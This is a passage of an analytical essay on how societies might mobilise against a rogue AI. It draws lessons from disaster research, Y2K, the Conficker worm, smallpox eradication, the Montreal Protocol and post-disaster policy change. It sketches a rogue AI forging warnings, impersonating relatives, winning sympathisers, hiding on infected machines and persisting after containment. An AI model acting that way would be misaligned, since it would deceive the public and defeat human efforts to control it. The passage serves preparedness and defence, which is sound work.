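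Most of this is compatible with Quarantelli's findings. He was writing about the hours and days when people rescue one another, whereas Picou studied the years that followed. People can also see when a flood has ended and agree that it is time to rebuild, but with pollution they may keep arguing about whether they are still in danger.

A rogue AI would probably resemble the oil spill more than the flood, because someone would have built it and it might be impossible to be certain that it was gone. The division might also start earlier, because the people most open to blame would be the developer's staff, who know the system best. If they expected every admission to appear in a lawsuit, they might hesitate to share what they knew while it was still useful. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to give some legal protection to information shared during an emergency, and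 by compensating victims quickly without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. Complete immunity would go too far, since it would remove a reason to prevent accidents and confirm many people's suspicion that the powerful protect one another.

### Would people unite against machines?

People might overcome some of these divisions if they faced a common enemy. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) examined a related idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, which reports six studies with a total of 3,312 participants. They reasoned that thinking about robots would make the differences between people seem smaller, since a Christian and a Muslim, for example, have different beliefs but are both made of flesh and blood.

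In one study, 181 people rated how anxious they felt about robots and about people of other races, religions, sexual orientations and nationalities. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced towards people, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25. Before fitting their statistical models, the psychologists subtracted each person's average response, a common correction for people who give high ratings to everything. But the correction can produce a negative correlation on its own, because anyone who rates robots above their personal average has to rate something else below it.

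The next study was an experiment in which participants read an article saying either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that this was largely a myth. The psychologists excluded 75 people who failed questions about the article, leaving 323. Those who had read that robots were taking more jobs reported less anxiety about other groups and objected to fewer of them as neighbours. Both differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. Prejudice against immigrants was also lower, but not significantly. Because there was no neutral group, the differences might have come partly from the reassuring article.

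Jackson and colleagues tried subtler reminders of robots in later studies. Participants became more willing to accept people from other groups as leaders or family members, and in an economic game they paid people from different groups more equally. The last two studies linked the effect to feeling close to all humans. Together, the six studies are reasonable evidence that the effect exists, at least briefly and in a questionnaire or a game.

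Outside these studies, automation often seems to have the opposite effect. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* says the same research found high levels of prejudice in the countries where automation was advancing fastest. The explanation it gives is that people may feel solidarity with other workers when they see a robot directly replace a human, but compete with one another when jobs slowly disappear for no obvious reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* also describes strained relations between native-born workers and immigrants.

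This suggests that a rogue AI would unite people only if they could see it as the cause of their troubles. Early in an emergency, they might see only failed payments and empty shops, and blame whichever group they already distrusted. Even when the cause was clear, many might think of the system as a particular company's or country's AI. None of these studies measured whether people would give something up for strangers, which a shutdown would require.

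### When messages fail or cannot be trusted

Communications survive most disasters. Quarantelli found that organisations usually had enough telephones and radios, and that people improvised with amateur radio or messengers on foot. Communication failed when important facts reached the wrong person, or when an exhausted official went home without writing anything down. But he was describing disasters that disrupt one town, and he excluded much larger catastrophes. An AI emergency could be that large, and responders might deliberately cut the networks to contain it. People could then still help those within walking distance, as the London passengers did, but groups in different places would struggle to coordinate.

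False messages are harder to study because natural disasters don't produce them. The closest case is probably the missile alert that a state employee sent to everyone in Hawaii by mistake in January 2018. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Although television showed people running from the beaches, Holdeman (2019), in *Hawaii False Alarm Missile Attack Caused Panic*, draws on research that found people "milling", the sociologists' term for asking others what they have heard and what they plan to do.

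Milling, or checking a warning with others before acting, takes time. That delay may be dangerous if the warning is real, but milling also protects people against false warnings. If an AI could forge only the official alert, people might still detect the forgery by checking with their neighbours. If it could also imitate relatives on the telephone and flood social media with invented witnesses, checking by phone or online might make the false warning more convincing. People would then do better to ask someone in person, or to call back on a number they already had. Local fire stations, pharmacies and places of worship could serve as agreed places to check a message, if officials could reach them without the internet.

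Disaster research is hardest to apply when some people do not want the response to succeed. Earthquakes have no supporters, but some people might support a rogue AI out of conviction, or because it paid them or persuaded them that it was the victim. A larger number might simply depend on it, such as a small firm that uses the same model to run its accounts or a lonely person who talks to it every evening. If officials asked them to switch it off, they would face a certain loss to prevent a harm they might not believe in. In Cordova, the wages for cleaning up the oil were enough to set neighbours against one another. Treating everyone who hesitated as a traitor would probably deepen that kind of division, whereas a replacement service or a visit from a volunteer would make it easier for people who merely depend on the AI to give it up.

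## What made past mobilisations against shared threats succeed or fail?

Neighbours can look after one another during a shutdown, but ending it takes technical work by many organisations at once. Before the year 2000, governments and companies worked together to repair computers that could not handle the new date. In 2009, rival security firms cooperated to fight a computer worm called Conficker. Over longer periods, countries eradicated smallpox and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Conficker group had the least time and was the only one whose opponent studied its methods and fought back. It kept the worm's author from reaching most of the infected computers but never managed to clean them.

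### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 computers might read the year as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail and that bank records would vanish, along with everyone's savings and debts. Auditors wondered whether they could approve the accounts of companies that might collapse.

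Planning for the Year 2000 problem started late, even though nobody could postpone the deadline. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, which a special committee of the US Senate published in February 1999, found that the country had no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running. Many company boards still saw the problem as one for their technicians.

A presidential council under John Koskinen was the main coordinator of Y2K work in the United States. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the council set up more than 20 working groups for industries such as electricity, banking and air travel, each chaired by a federal agency, with trade associations as members. In December 1998, delegates from about 120 countries attended a first meeting at the United Nations. Koskinen guessed that half of them weren't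 sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to a second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had serious national programmes. A World Bank-funded cooperation centre helped governments share what they had learned.

Companies had reason to hide how far behind they were, because admitting it could scare off customers or lead to a lawsuit. The US securities regulator reminded listed companies that the law against fraud covered what they disclosed about their readiness, and it took action against brokers who failed to report theirs. Other companies could choose what to disclose, but a law of October 1998 limited their liability for information shared in good faith and eased their worry that comparing notes with competitors would break antitrust law. Industries began to publish reports on one another, with banks assessing the telephone companies and telephone companies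 assessing the power companies. Each could then see whether its repairs would be wasted because a supplier had done nothing. Operators would need the same kind of assurance before a joint shutdown.

On the night, 175 to 200 people staffed a national information centre that rated each industry green, yellow or red. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty for the same hazard. Hundreds of computers went wrong, but the faults caused no serious disruption. Some payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme, arrived late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time.

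The Senate committee puts US spending on Y2K at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, though one consultancy estimated at least $150 billion. Worldwide, The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* gives about $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives nearly £400 billion, then worth more than $600 billion. Organisations had no agreed way of counting these costs, and some of the money probably paid for equipment they would have bought later anyway.

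### Was the work on the date problem necessary?

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending on the Y2K bug looks unproductive, or at least misdirected, in retrospect. His later Crooked Timber post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), gives two pieces of evidence. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and had no serious problems. Countries that had ignored the problem also got through 1 January 2000 without unusual trouble. This surprised many governments, and Quiggin's *Y2K* recalls official advice to avoid travelling to Italy and Russia.

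The evidence from financial years is persuasive for accounting software, but less so for machines that check today's date. The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, replied that Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. That answer works for Vietnam but not for Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers. Barton, in the *New Zealand Herald*, reports Logan's analogy with a homeowner who regrets paying for fire insurance because the house didn't burn down.

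The Senate committee offers other explanations. Countries that started late copied American tools and experience, and did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed. Some switched to manual operation for the night or set their clocks back. Others kept quiet about their failures. Germany, Britain and 30 other countries reported no incidents to the cooperation centre, although reliable news services had reported some in many of them. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, blamed the silence on embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

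If the late starters succeeded partly by copying, their success is poor evidence that the early starters wasted their money. A tool for finding faulty dates is a single-best-effort good, and the countries that waited got it almost free. But the sceptics have strong evidence about the chips built into equipment. In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged the spending necessary, but it had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, argued that a burst of work in the last six months might have averted serious disruption, but that a little foresight decades earlier would have avoided much of the problem. The repairs to large software systems were probably worth doing, and much of the work on chips probably was not.

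A similar argument would probably follow any successful response to a rogue AI. If operators disconnected early and nothing terrible happened, many people would conclude that the shutdown was unnecessary, and the operators who stayed online would appear to prove it.

The comparison is otherwise weak. The date fault did not change while people were repairing it, and a company that fixed its own computers got most of the benefit itself. Responders to a rogue AI would have no set date to work towards. Published reports on which industries were ready were useful in 1999, but similar reports would also show the AI which industries were not.

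### How rivals contained the Conficker worm

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), appeared on 21 November 2008. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had repaired four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the repair. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to break into one research institute's monitoring network, mostly because of older worms. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000. Conficker eventually infected at least five million computers, including some that belonged to the British, French and German armed forces.

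The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that someone else controls remotely. Every day each computer used the date to calculate the same list of 250 internet addresses and checked them all for new instructions. The worm's author could calculate the list too, and had to register only one address to take control. Researchers who had taken the program apart could also calculate the list in advance and register the addresses first, but they had to register all 250 every day to keep the author out.

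This was a weakest-link problem, in which missing a single address could defeat the whole effort, so the defenders had to be extremely reliable. If they had blocked each address with a probability of 99.9%, they would have had a 78% chance of blocking all 250 on a given day, and about a 1 in 1,800 chance of doing so every day for a 30-day month.

In late 2008 the security company FireEye had used the same method against a botnet named Srizbi, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to register the addresses, and the criminals regained control. The effort against Conficker nearly failed in the same way. Piscitello (2010) recounts in *Conficker Summary and Review* that one small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense until other companies began to contribute. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system and employed Piscitello,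 agreed to waive its fees. On 3 February 2009, after the worm had been spreading for 74 days, people from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that run .com and other large groups of addresses agreed on a joint plan in Atlanta, where many of them were attending a conference.

The group that formed around this plan, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, had no budget, legal authority or formal structure. Competing security companies pooled their data at a university, which they regarded as neutral. Members' stated reasons for joining included stopping the threat, but also publicity, professional contacts and data that some hoped to make money from. These private benefits may explain why volunteers did work that Olson's theory predicts they would leave to others.

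The group announced itself on 12 February. Four days later, researchers found a version of the worm that could receive updates without using the list of addresses. Another version followed within weeks, set to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. These were spread across the national registries of more than 100 countries, which control addresses with endings such as .cn and .de. Each infected computer would try only 500 of the addresses a day, so a single address the defenders missed would reach about 1% of those computers in a day. The worm's author had accepted slower control of the botnet in order to give the defenders 200 times as many addresses to block.

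ICANN had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to cooperate, and it had never tried to coordinate them all in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, and one registry accused it of making threats. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello regards this as a serious obstacle, because even one day's delay matters when the list changes daily. The great majority agreed anyway. The Chinese registry, which the group had expected to be difficult, cooperated within days of a local holiday and blocked every address on its list, apparently without checking whether any had legitimate owners.

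On 1 April the group blocked every address and nothing happened. A week later the worm's author used its new ability to pass updates directly between infected computers to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus protection. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that nearly a million people paid $50 to $100 each for the fake program. Police in several countries arrested members of the fraud ring in 2011. When The Rendon Group published its study, nobody had publicly identified the worm's author.

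By then, nearly a million computers had moved to the new version, some because the group had made mistakes in its lists and missed addresses on 10 and 17 March. Volunteers with full-time jobs found it hard to check everything twice. Several members later said that two or three paid staff might have prevented the mistakes.

Almost all of the 15 members The Rendon Group interviewed considered the containment a success, but they were judging their own work and could not know what the author would have done without them. According to the study, the author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity. Some members said that a determined author would have found a gap. The episode therefore shows that rivals can organise quickly across more than 100 countries, but it is weaker evidence that their method would have worked against an opponent who kept trying.

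### The computers that nobody cleaned

A year after the Conficker worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried its first two versions. Members of the Conficker Working Group described their effort to clean infected computers as an "absolute failure", although a free patch had been available since before the outbreak. The worm used little of a computer's power, so owners seldom noticed it, and it blocked the websites that offered help. People with pirated copies of Windows often did not install updates, and people who cleaned a computer sometimes reinfected it from a memory stick. Hospitals also had trouble with reinfected medical equipment, much as countries had reinfected one another with smallpox.

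Money was also a problem because, according to The Rendon Group, a company could earn fees by cleaning up one internet provider's customers, but nobody would pay it to clean up the whole internet. Some members thought the group should have worked on removal from the start, while others thought it should never have tried.

Asghari and colleagues followed the clean-up for almost six years. When an infected computer tried one of the blocked addresses, it reached a server that the defenders had set up to record such attempts. The researchers used these records to estimate how fast infections grew and declined in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had created national centres that worked with internet providers to warn and help customers, but infections declined no faster there than the countries' other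 characteristics would predict. Owners seemed to replace old computers faster than they removed the worm. Infections lasted longer in countries where more people used unlicensed software and technology was less developed.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove a rogue AI from millions of home computers by asking their owners, but it doesn't show how well an urgent campaign would work. Germany did much of its work on Conficker before its centre opened in 2010. By then the botnet had been contained and Conficker's creator had abandoned it, so internet providers may have seen little point in bothering customers about a harmless infection. The machines were still vulnerable, though, and some also carried GameoverZeus, a later and more harmful botnet. If responders contained a rogue AI and the public lost interest, the containment would have to hold for as long as any copy survived.

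### What held the Conficker group together, and what wore it out

At first nearly everyone in the group knew everyone else. Its mailing list then grew quickly, reaching at least 300 people by late March. Making decisions on the list became difficult, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading the messages. In mid-March, while the list was still growing, the group split into teams for tasks such as analysing the worm and registering addresses. A core of about a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. Nearly everyone thought this was an improvement, and many wished they had done it sooner, but the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing.

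The Conficker group could not have stayed small, because it needed the cooperation of registries and internet providers that its members had never met. As one member put it, "You can't control who gets infected." Piscitello doubts that anyone could have listed everybody who received sensitive information. This would be more dangerous with a rogue AI, which could apply to join under dozens of invented names. Recruiting members through people they have met in person would give a group some protection, but it would also leave out people the group needs. One researcher stayed outside the Conficker group for more than a month because nobody had invited him.

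The US government took little part. One member described its contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which was slightly unfair because government money had paid for one of the most important analyses of the worm. The national computer emergency team did not join the mailing list until mid-March, after the worst of the slips had begun. Officials who did join mostly collected information without sharing any, and some presented the group's research in secret briefings without saying where it came from. This was discourteous and also risky, because researchers who see their own preliminary finding in a government report may mistake it for independent confirmation.

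Members disagreed about what they wanted instead. Some wanted public money or a formal way to raise the alarm. Others thought foreign registries would have been less willing to help if the US government had taken a leading role, and the easy cooperation with China supports their view. Everyone who raised the subject wanted stronger law enforcement, and some thought that only the police could end such a threat permanently. Several also complained about the law. A Canadian statute against running programs on other people's computers without permission was aimed at criminals, but it also prevented defenders from sending out a cure.

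Nobody seems to have added up how much work and money the effort took. The Rendon Group mentions hundreds of hours of work, which must be far too low for so many people over more than a year. Registries absorbed the cost of blocking addresses and checking which ones already had innocent owners, and by late 2009 some had announced that they would stop. When asked what they would tell their earlier selves, members most often said to prepare for a longer effort. They had postponed one piece of technical work because it would take six months and they expected to be finished by then. From February onwards they asked how the effort would end, but they never agreed on an answer.

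While the group fighting Conficker was focused on that worm, a botnet called Zeus that stole from bank accounts grew large. One member thought this was no coincidence. Another believed the group could have handled two such threats at once, but a third said one would have got through.

### How far the worm resembles a rogue AI

Conficker is the only threat in this section that spread by itself, hid from the owners of the computers it used, and changed when the defenders announced what they were doing. The defenders' experience suggests that responders should keep some methods secret and expect any measure they publish to work for weeks at most.

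But Conficker could not devise new tactics. Its author had to write each new version, which took weeks, and an infected computer did very little without instructions. The defenders could therefore make millions of machines almost harmless by cutting them off from the author. A copy of a rogue AI might carry on without instructions, so cutting its communications would stop it from coordinating with other copies but not from continuing to act on its own.

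Conficker was also more predictable than an AI. Once researchers had taken it apart, they knew every address it would try to contact on every future day, whereas analysts can copy an AI model's weights and still be unable to say what it will do next. But defenders would have fewer machines to search for an AI, because a capable model needs much more hardware than Conficker, which ran on ordinary Windows computers.

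### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before countries eradicated it. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), which adopted the goal the following year. Little happened until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified programme under an American, D. A. Henderson. At the time there were probably 10 million or more cases a year. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent staff and money to West and Central Africa. International donors gave $98 million, and the affected countries spent roughly $200 million of their own.

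The smallpox eradication programme originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In crowded parts of India the disease survived even where coverage was high, because the people whom vaccinators missed tended to live near one another. A better method emerged in late 1966, when William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone during an outbreak. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated people around each patient and in the places where the disease was likely to spread next. The outbreak ended even though vaccinators had not reached much of the region's population.

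This method, which the WHO called surveillance and containment, suited smallpox particularly well. Patients became infectious at about the time they became visibly ill. Their rash was easy to recognise, so searchers could show a photograph of it in a market and ask who had seen a case. Symptoms usually appeared 10 to 14 days after exposure, and vaccination within about three days often prevented them, so a team that arrived promptly could protect people who had already been exposed. Indian health workers visited tens of millions of homes in repeated searches during the mid-1970s. Some vaccinators used force on people who refused, which ended some outbreaks and left lasting resentment.

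For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be to find infected machines and protect the systems connected to them. This would do far less harm than a general shutdown, because factories and hospitals elsewhere could keep working. But it depends on cases being visible. Smallpox had no silent carriers or animal hosts, and it spread mainly between people in close contact. An AI could infect a machine without causing visible symptoms, and the next machine it infected could be on another continent. Searchers would probably need an automatic way to recognise its files or network traffic before they could use this method.

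The smallpox campaign found a workable way to decide when to stop. The last person to catch the disease naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977, but the WHO did not declare smallpox eradicated until 1980. It first required at least two years of active searching in each country after the last known case, offered a reward to anyone who reported a new one, and had independent commissions check the results. Two years without a case was convincing evidence because the virus cannot lie dormant in a person for years and then start to spread. Two years without activity would be much weaker evidence about an AI that could remain switched off and be started again.

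Cooperation between the Cold War rivals had limits, too. Both wanted smallpox gone, so neither had to give up anything it valued to fight the disease. But both wanted to keep the virus itself. Soviet scientists were secretly trying to turn it into a weapon while their government donated vaccine, and both countries kept laboratory stocks after eradication. Rivals who worked together to delete a rogue AI might likewise each be tempted to keep a copy for study.

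### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy ozone, the gas that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

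The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. But it also let a large majority of members vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new treaty. After measurements improved and work on alternatives sped up, members agreed to a complete phase-out, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

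Substitutes made cutting CFCs affordable. Spray cans could use other gases, and large chemical companies expected to sell the replacements. DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation but announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain many times the cost of cutting CFCs even if no other country joined. The countries therefore had the great advantage of being what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to act alone.

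The treaty then gave other countries reasons to join. It would take effect only when countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined, so early members knew they would not be acting alone. Members could not trade in CFCs with outsiders, so as membership grew, outsiders had fewer countries to trade with. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India demanded help with the costs, and joined after members created a fund in 1990. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into it. Every country eventually ratified the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and some decades later over Antarctica.

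Cheating still occurred. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists took years to notice the increase, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air without first finding the factory that emits them.

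Trade restrictions and payments could help before an AI emergency, for example by persuading countries to register large clusters of chips, but they would be too slow during one. AI could also be harder to replace than CFCs were. A factory could switch to another chemical, but a firm that has handed its accounts and customer service to AI may have no staff left who can do the work. Substitutes for AI exist mainly where organisations have kept older software or trained people in reserve.

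### What the four cases have in common

The table adds a hypothetical rogue AI to the four cases.

| Case | Deadline | Visibility of the threat | Necessary actors | Substitutes | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Fixed and public | Known flaw, uncertain effects | Most organisations with computers, each mainly for itself | Repaired software or manual work | Securities law and pressure from auditors and customers |
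| Conficker | 1 April 2009 for one version | Clear to researchers, hidden from owners | Over 100 registries to contain it, millions of owners to remove it | Free repair | None |
| Smallpox | None | Obvious rash | Every country with cases | None needed | Mostly persuasion, some force |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Set by treaty | Measurable with instruments | A few large producers, then all governments | Other chemicals | Trade restrictions and payments |
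| Rogue AI | Unknown | Possibly hidden | Developers, cloud companies and perhaps every owner of enough chips | Few for firms that depend on AI | Varies by country |

Smallpox eradication and the removal of Conficker were both weakest-link tasks, but only the first succeeded. Smallpox workers took the vaccine to people who had not been vaccinated, in villages that no road reached. Responders to Conficker published a remedy and waited for computer owners to fetch it. Internet providers could have identified most infected customers remotely, but nobody paid or required them to, so distance alone does not explain the difference. If the last copies of a rogue AI were on private computers, responders would need paid teams to contact the owners, and the legal power to disconnect a machine whose owner did not respond.

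Enforcement was not always necessary. The registries blocked Conficker's addresses without it, at least for a year, because each had only a small task and could see others doing theirs. The year 2000 repairs needed only a little enforcement, since most organisations were protecting themselves. Enforcement mattered much more for CFCs, because a country that stayed out of the agreement could have kept selling a profitable product.

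### The efforts that failed

Four cases cannot prove much, and three of these are famous largely because they succeeded. People who study only successes may attribute them to features that failed efforts also had. It would be fairer to compare each success with a similar effort that failed.

The WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, spent far more on it than on smallpox, and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. The two campaigns had much the same members and enthusiasm. But malaria had no vaccine, many people carried the parasite without being ill, and mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT. International goodwill was therefore not enough, and the campaign that failed was the one against an opponent that could adapt, though only by evolution. Polio complicates the comparison. It has good vaccines, but most infected people show no symptoms, and the campaign missed its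 original target of eradication by 2000.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came in 1997, ten years after the Montreal Protocol, and many of the same governments backed it. It had no trade restrictions, and the world had no cheap replacement for coal and oil. The United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. Defenders used the same technique against Srizbi as against Conficker, but with Srizbi one company tried to pay for it alone.

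These pairs suggest that visible cases, cheap remedies and shared costs help a mobilisation succeed, though other differences within each pair could also explain the results. People responding to a rogue AI could arrange to share costs, but they would have less control over whether cases are visible or remedies are cheap.

Time is a further difficulty. Countries took 18 years from adopting the goal of eradicating smallpox to the last natural case, and 22 years from the first warning about CFCs to the ban in rich countries. The smallpox campaign had time to recover from a disappointing first eight years. Most of the serious work on the year 2000 problem took about five years. An AI that copied itself might leave responders only days, and the one past case that required anything like that speed achieved only containment.

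Conficker provides some evidence that preparation can save time. The defenders needed 74 days to agree on a joint plan against the first versions, but less than three weeks to extend it to most of the world's registries, because by then they had an organisation and a technique that worked. ICANN also had contact details for the registries, though some were out of date. Afterwards it set out to find a named security contact at each registry and created a fast procedure for registries to request emergency exemptions from their contracts.

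## Does a first serious incident lead to lasting action?

ICANN improved its emergency procedures after Conficker because it had just seen the old ones fail. Many people who worry about AI hope for a similar response on a larger scale, in which a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that reveals a larger danger, persuades governments and companies to act in time. Some past disasters did bring quick change. The explosion at Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, and the accident at Three Mile Island led American power companies to inspect one another's reactors. But many disasters have changed very little, and those that brought quick change mostly struck when somebody already had a remedy.

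### How a disaster becomes a law

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory that three things have to come together before a government changes course. Officials have to notice a problem, a workable proposal has to exist, and the politics have to be favourable, which depends on the public mood, the parties in power and the interest groups. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly, and advocates can push their proposal through.

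A disaster mainly makes people notice the problem. A group that starts drafting a proposal afterwards may finish when officials have moved on. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a deadlock in the US Congress over oil pollution, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It helped that members had long been arguing over such laws.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these potential focusing events, meaning events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and officials at almost the same time. The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract, and because counting only the disasters that changed policy would make the theory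 impossible to disprove.

Attention doesn't always lead to action. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but seldom change the law, partly because more attention mobilises campaigners on every side. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned from a disaster, since many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change. More often, officials act after several similar events have exposed the same weakness.

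They studied Covid-19 by counting how often the *New York Times* and members of Congress mentioned infectious diseases between 1995 and 2020, and found that the pandemic had a profound effect on both. Yet the pandemic did not fit Birkland's definition, because experts had expected one and the harm built up over weeks. In early 2021, they saw little sign of lessons that would help with the next pandemic. An AI that spread slowly through computer networks might have a similar effect, with each day's news only a little worse than the last.

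### When shocks have led to international agreements

A national law would not apply to copies of an AI running abroad, so it matters whether serious incidents also lead to international agreements. This table compares seven events.

| Event | Harm to other countries | Cause | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Clear | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | Strongly suspected | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
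| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Clear | Two treaties within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Spread to many countries | Clear | Revised health regulations in 2005 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight | Clear | Non-binding action plan |
| Ebola, 2014 | Mostly West Africa | Clear | No new binding agreement |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Worldwide | Disputed | Pandemic treaty adopted in 2025 |

Four of the seven incidents led to binding rules, and in all four the harm crossed borders on a large scale. Three Mile Island released little radiation and exposed failings that the United States could correct alone, so other governments mostly sent observers and reviewed their own plants. The Soviet government did not disclose the Chernobyl explosion until workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation two days later, and its neighbours realised that no treaty had obliged it to warn them.

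In the three quickest cases, negotiators also had earlier work to build on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both Cold War blocs belonged to, had published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on warning neighbours and sending help, and it turned them into treaties after Chernobyl. Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole. The World Health Organization had been trying to revise its regulations since 1995, and the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, made that work more urgent. For Covid-19, governments did not decide to negotiate a new treaty until December 2021, and the negotiations took more than three years. By then the United States had withdrawn from the talks, and the remaining governments had postponed the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs.

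A clear cause seems to help, but it is not essential. Suspicion between the United States and China over the origin of Covid-19 made cooperation harder. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

These are famous cases, and seven is a small number to explain with several overlapping conditions. Some subjects are also easier to agree on than others. The 1986 treaties covered what governments should do after an accident, but governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

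### Would people recognise an AI warning shot?

A warning shot would help only if it came early enough and people drew the right conclusion from it, and neither is certain. An AI capable of frightening every government might already be too capable to contain. A severe disaster could also leave officials too busy with its effects to prevent the next one.

People may not connect the harm with AI. If someone used a chatbot to help design a virus, the virus might carry no sign of it. The origin of an outbreak can also be hard to trace, and researchers are still unsure where the 1918 influenza began. The chatbot's developer might have evidence, but only if it had kept the conversations and could identify the relevant ones. A careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts or run a model on a private computer.

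Even when the cause is clear, the response may be to use more AI. After a cyberattack by AI agents, companies would have good reason to buy AI systems to defend themselves. After an epidemic, governments would want AI to help find a vaccine. These decisions may be sensible, but they would do little to limit the development of more dangerous systems.

People can also get used to a danger that grows in small steps. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. Although the second attack was less sophisticated, it became much more famous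 because it disrupted people's daily lives.

Events other than disasters can also attract attention. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised governments by showing what AI could do, and within about a year they had created the first AI safety institutes and held a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration they signed there was not binding. Surprise was apparently enough to make governments set up new offices and meet, but they were not yet willing to accept limits on themselves.

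### Power companies that inspected one another

The Three Mile Island accident transformed the American nuclear industry, though it produced no treaty. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews and finds that safety practices before the accident had been appalling. In December 1979, about nine months after the accident, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and agreed to pay for it themselves. Rees describes the industry's change as a surprising success for self-regulation.

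INPO sends experienced nuclear operators to examine each plant and tell its managers what they are doing badly. It then grades the plant, and company heads learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A chief executive who could ignore a government fine might find it harder to ignore a poor grade that their peers know about.

Each company depended on the others' safety in two ways. First, under the US Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were insuring one another. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Second, another accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country,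 however well its owner ran it. This was a weakest-link problem, so the best companies had a strong reason to help the worst.

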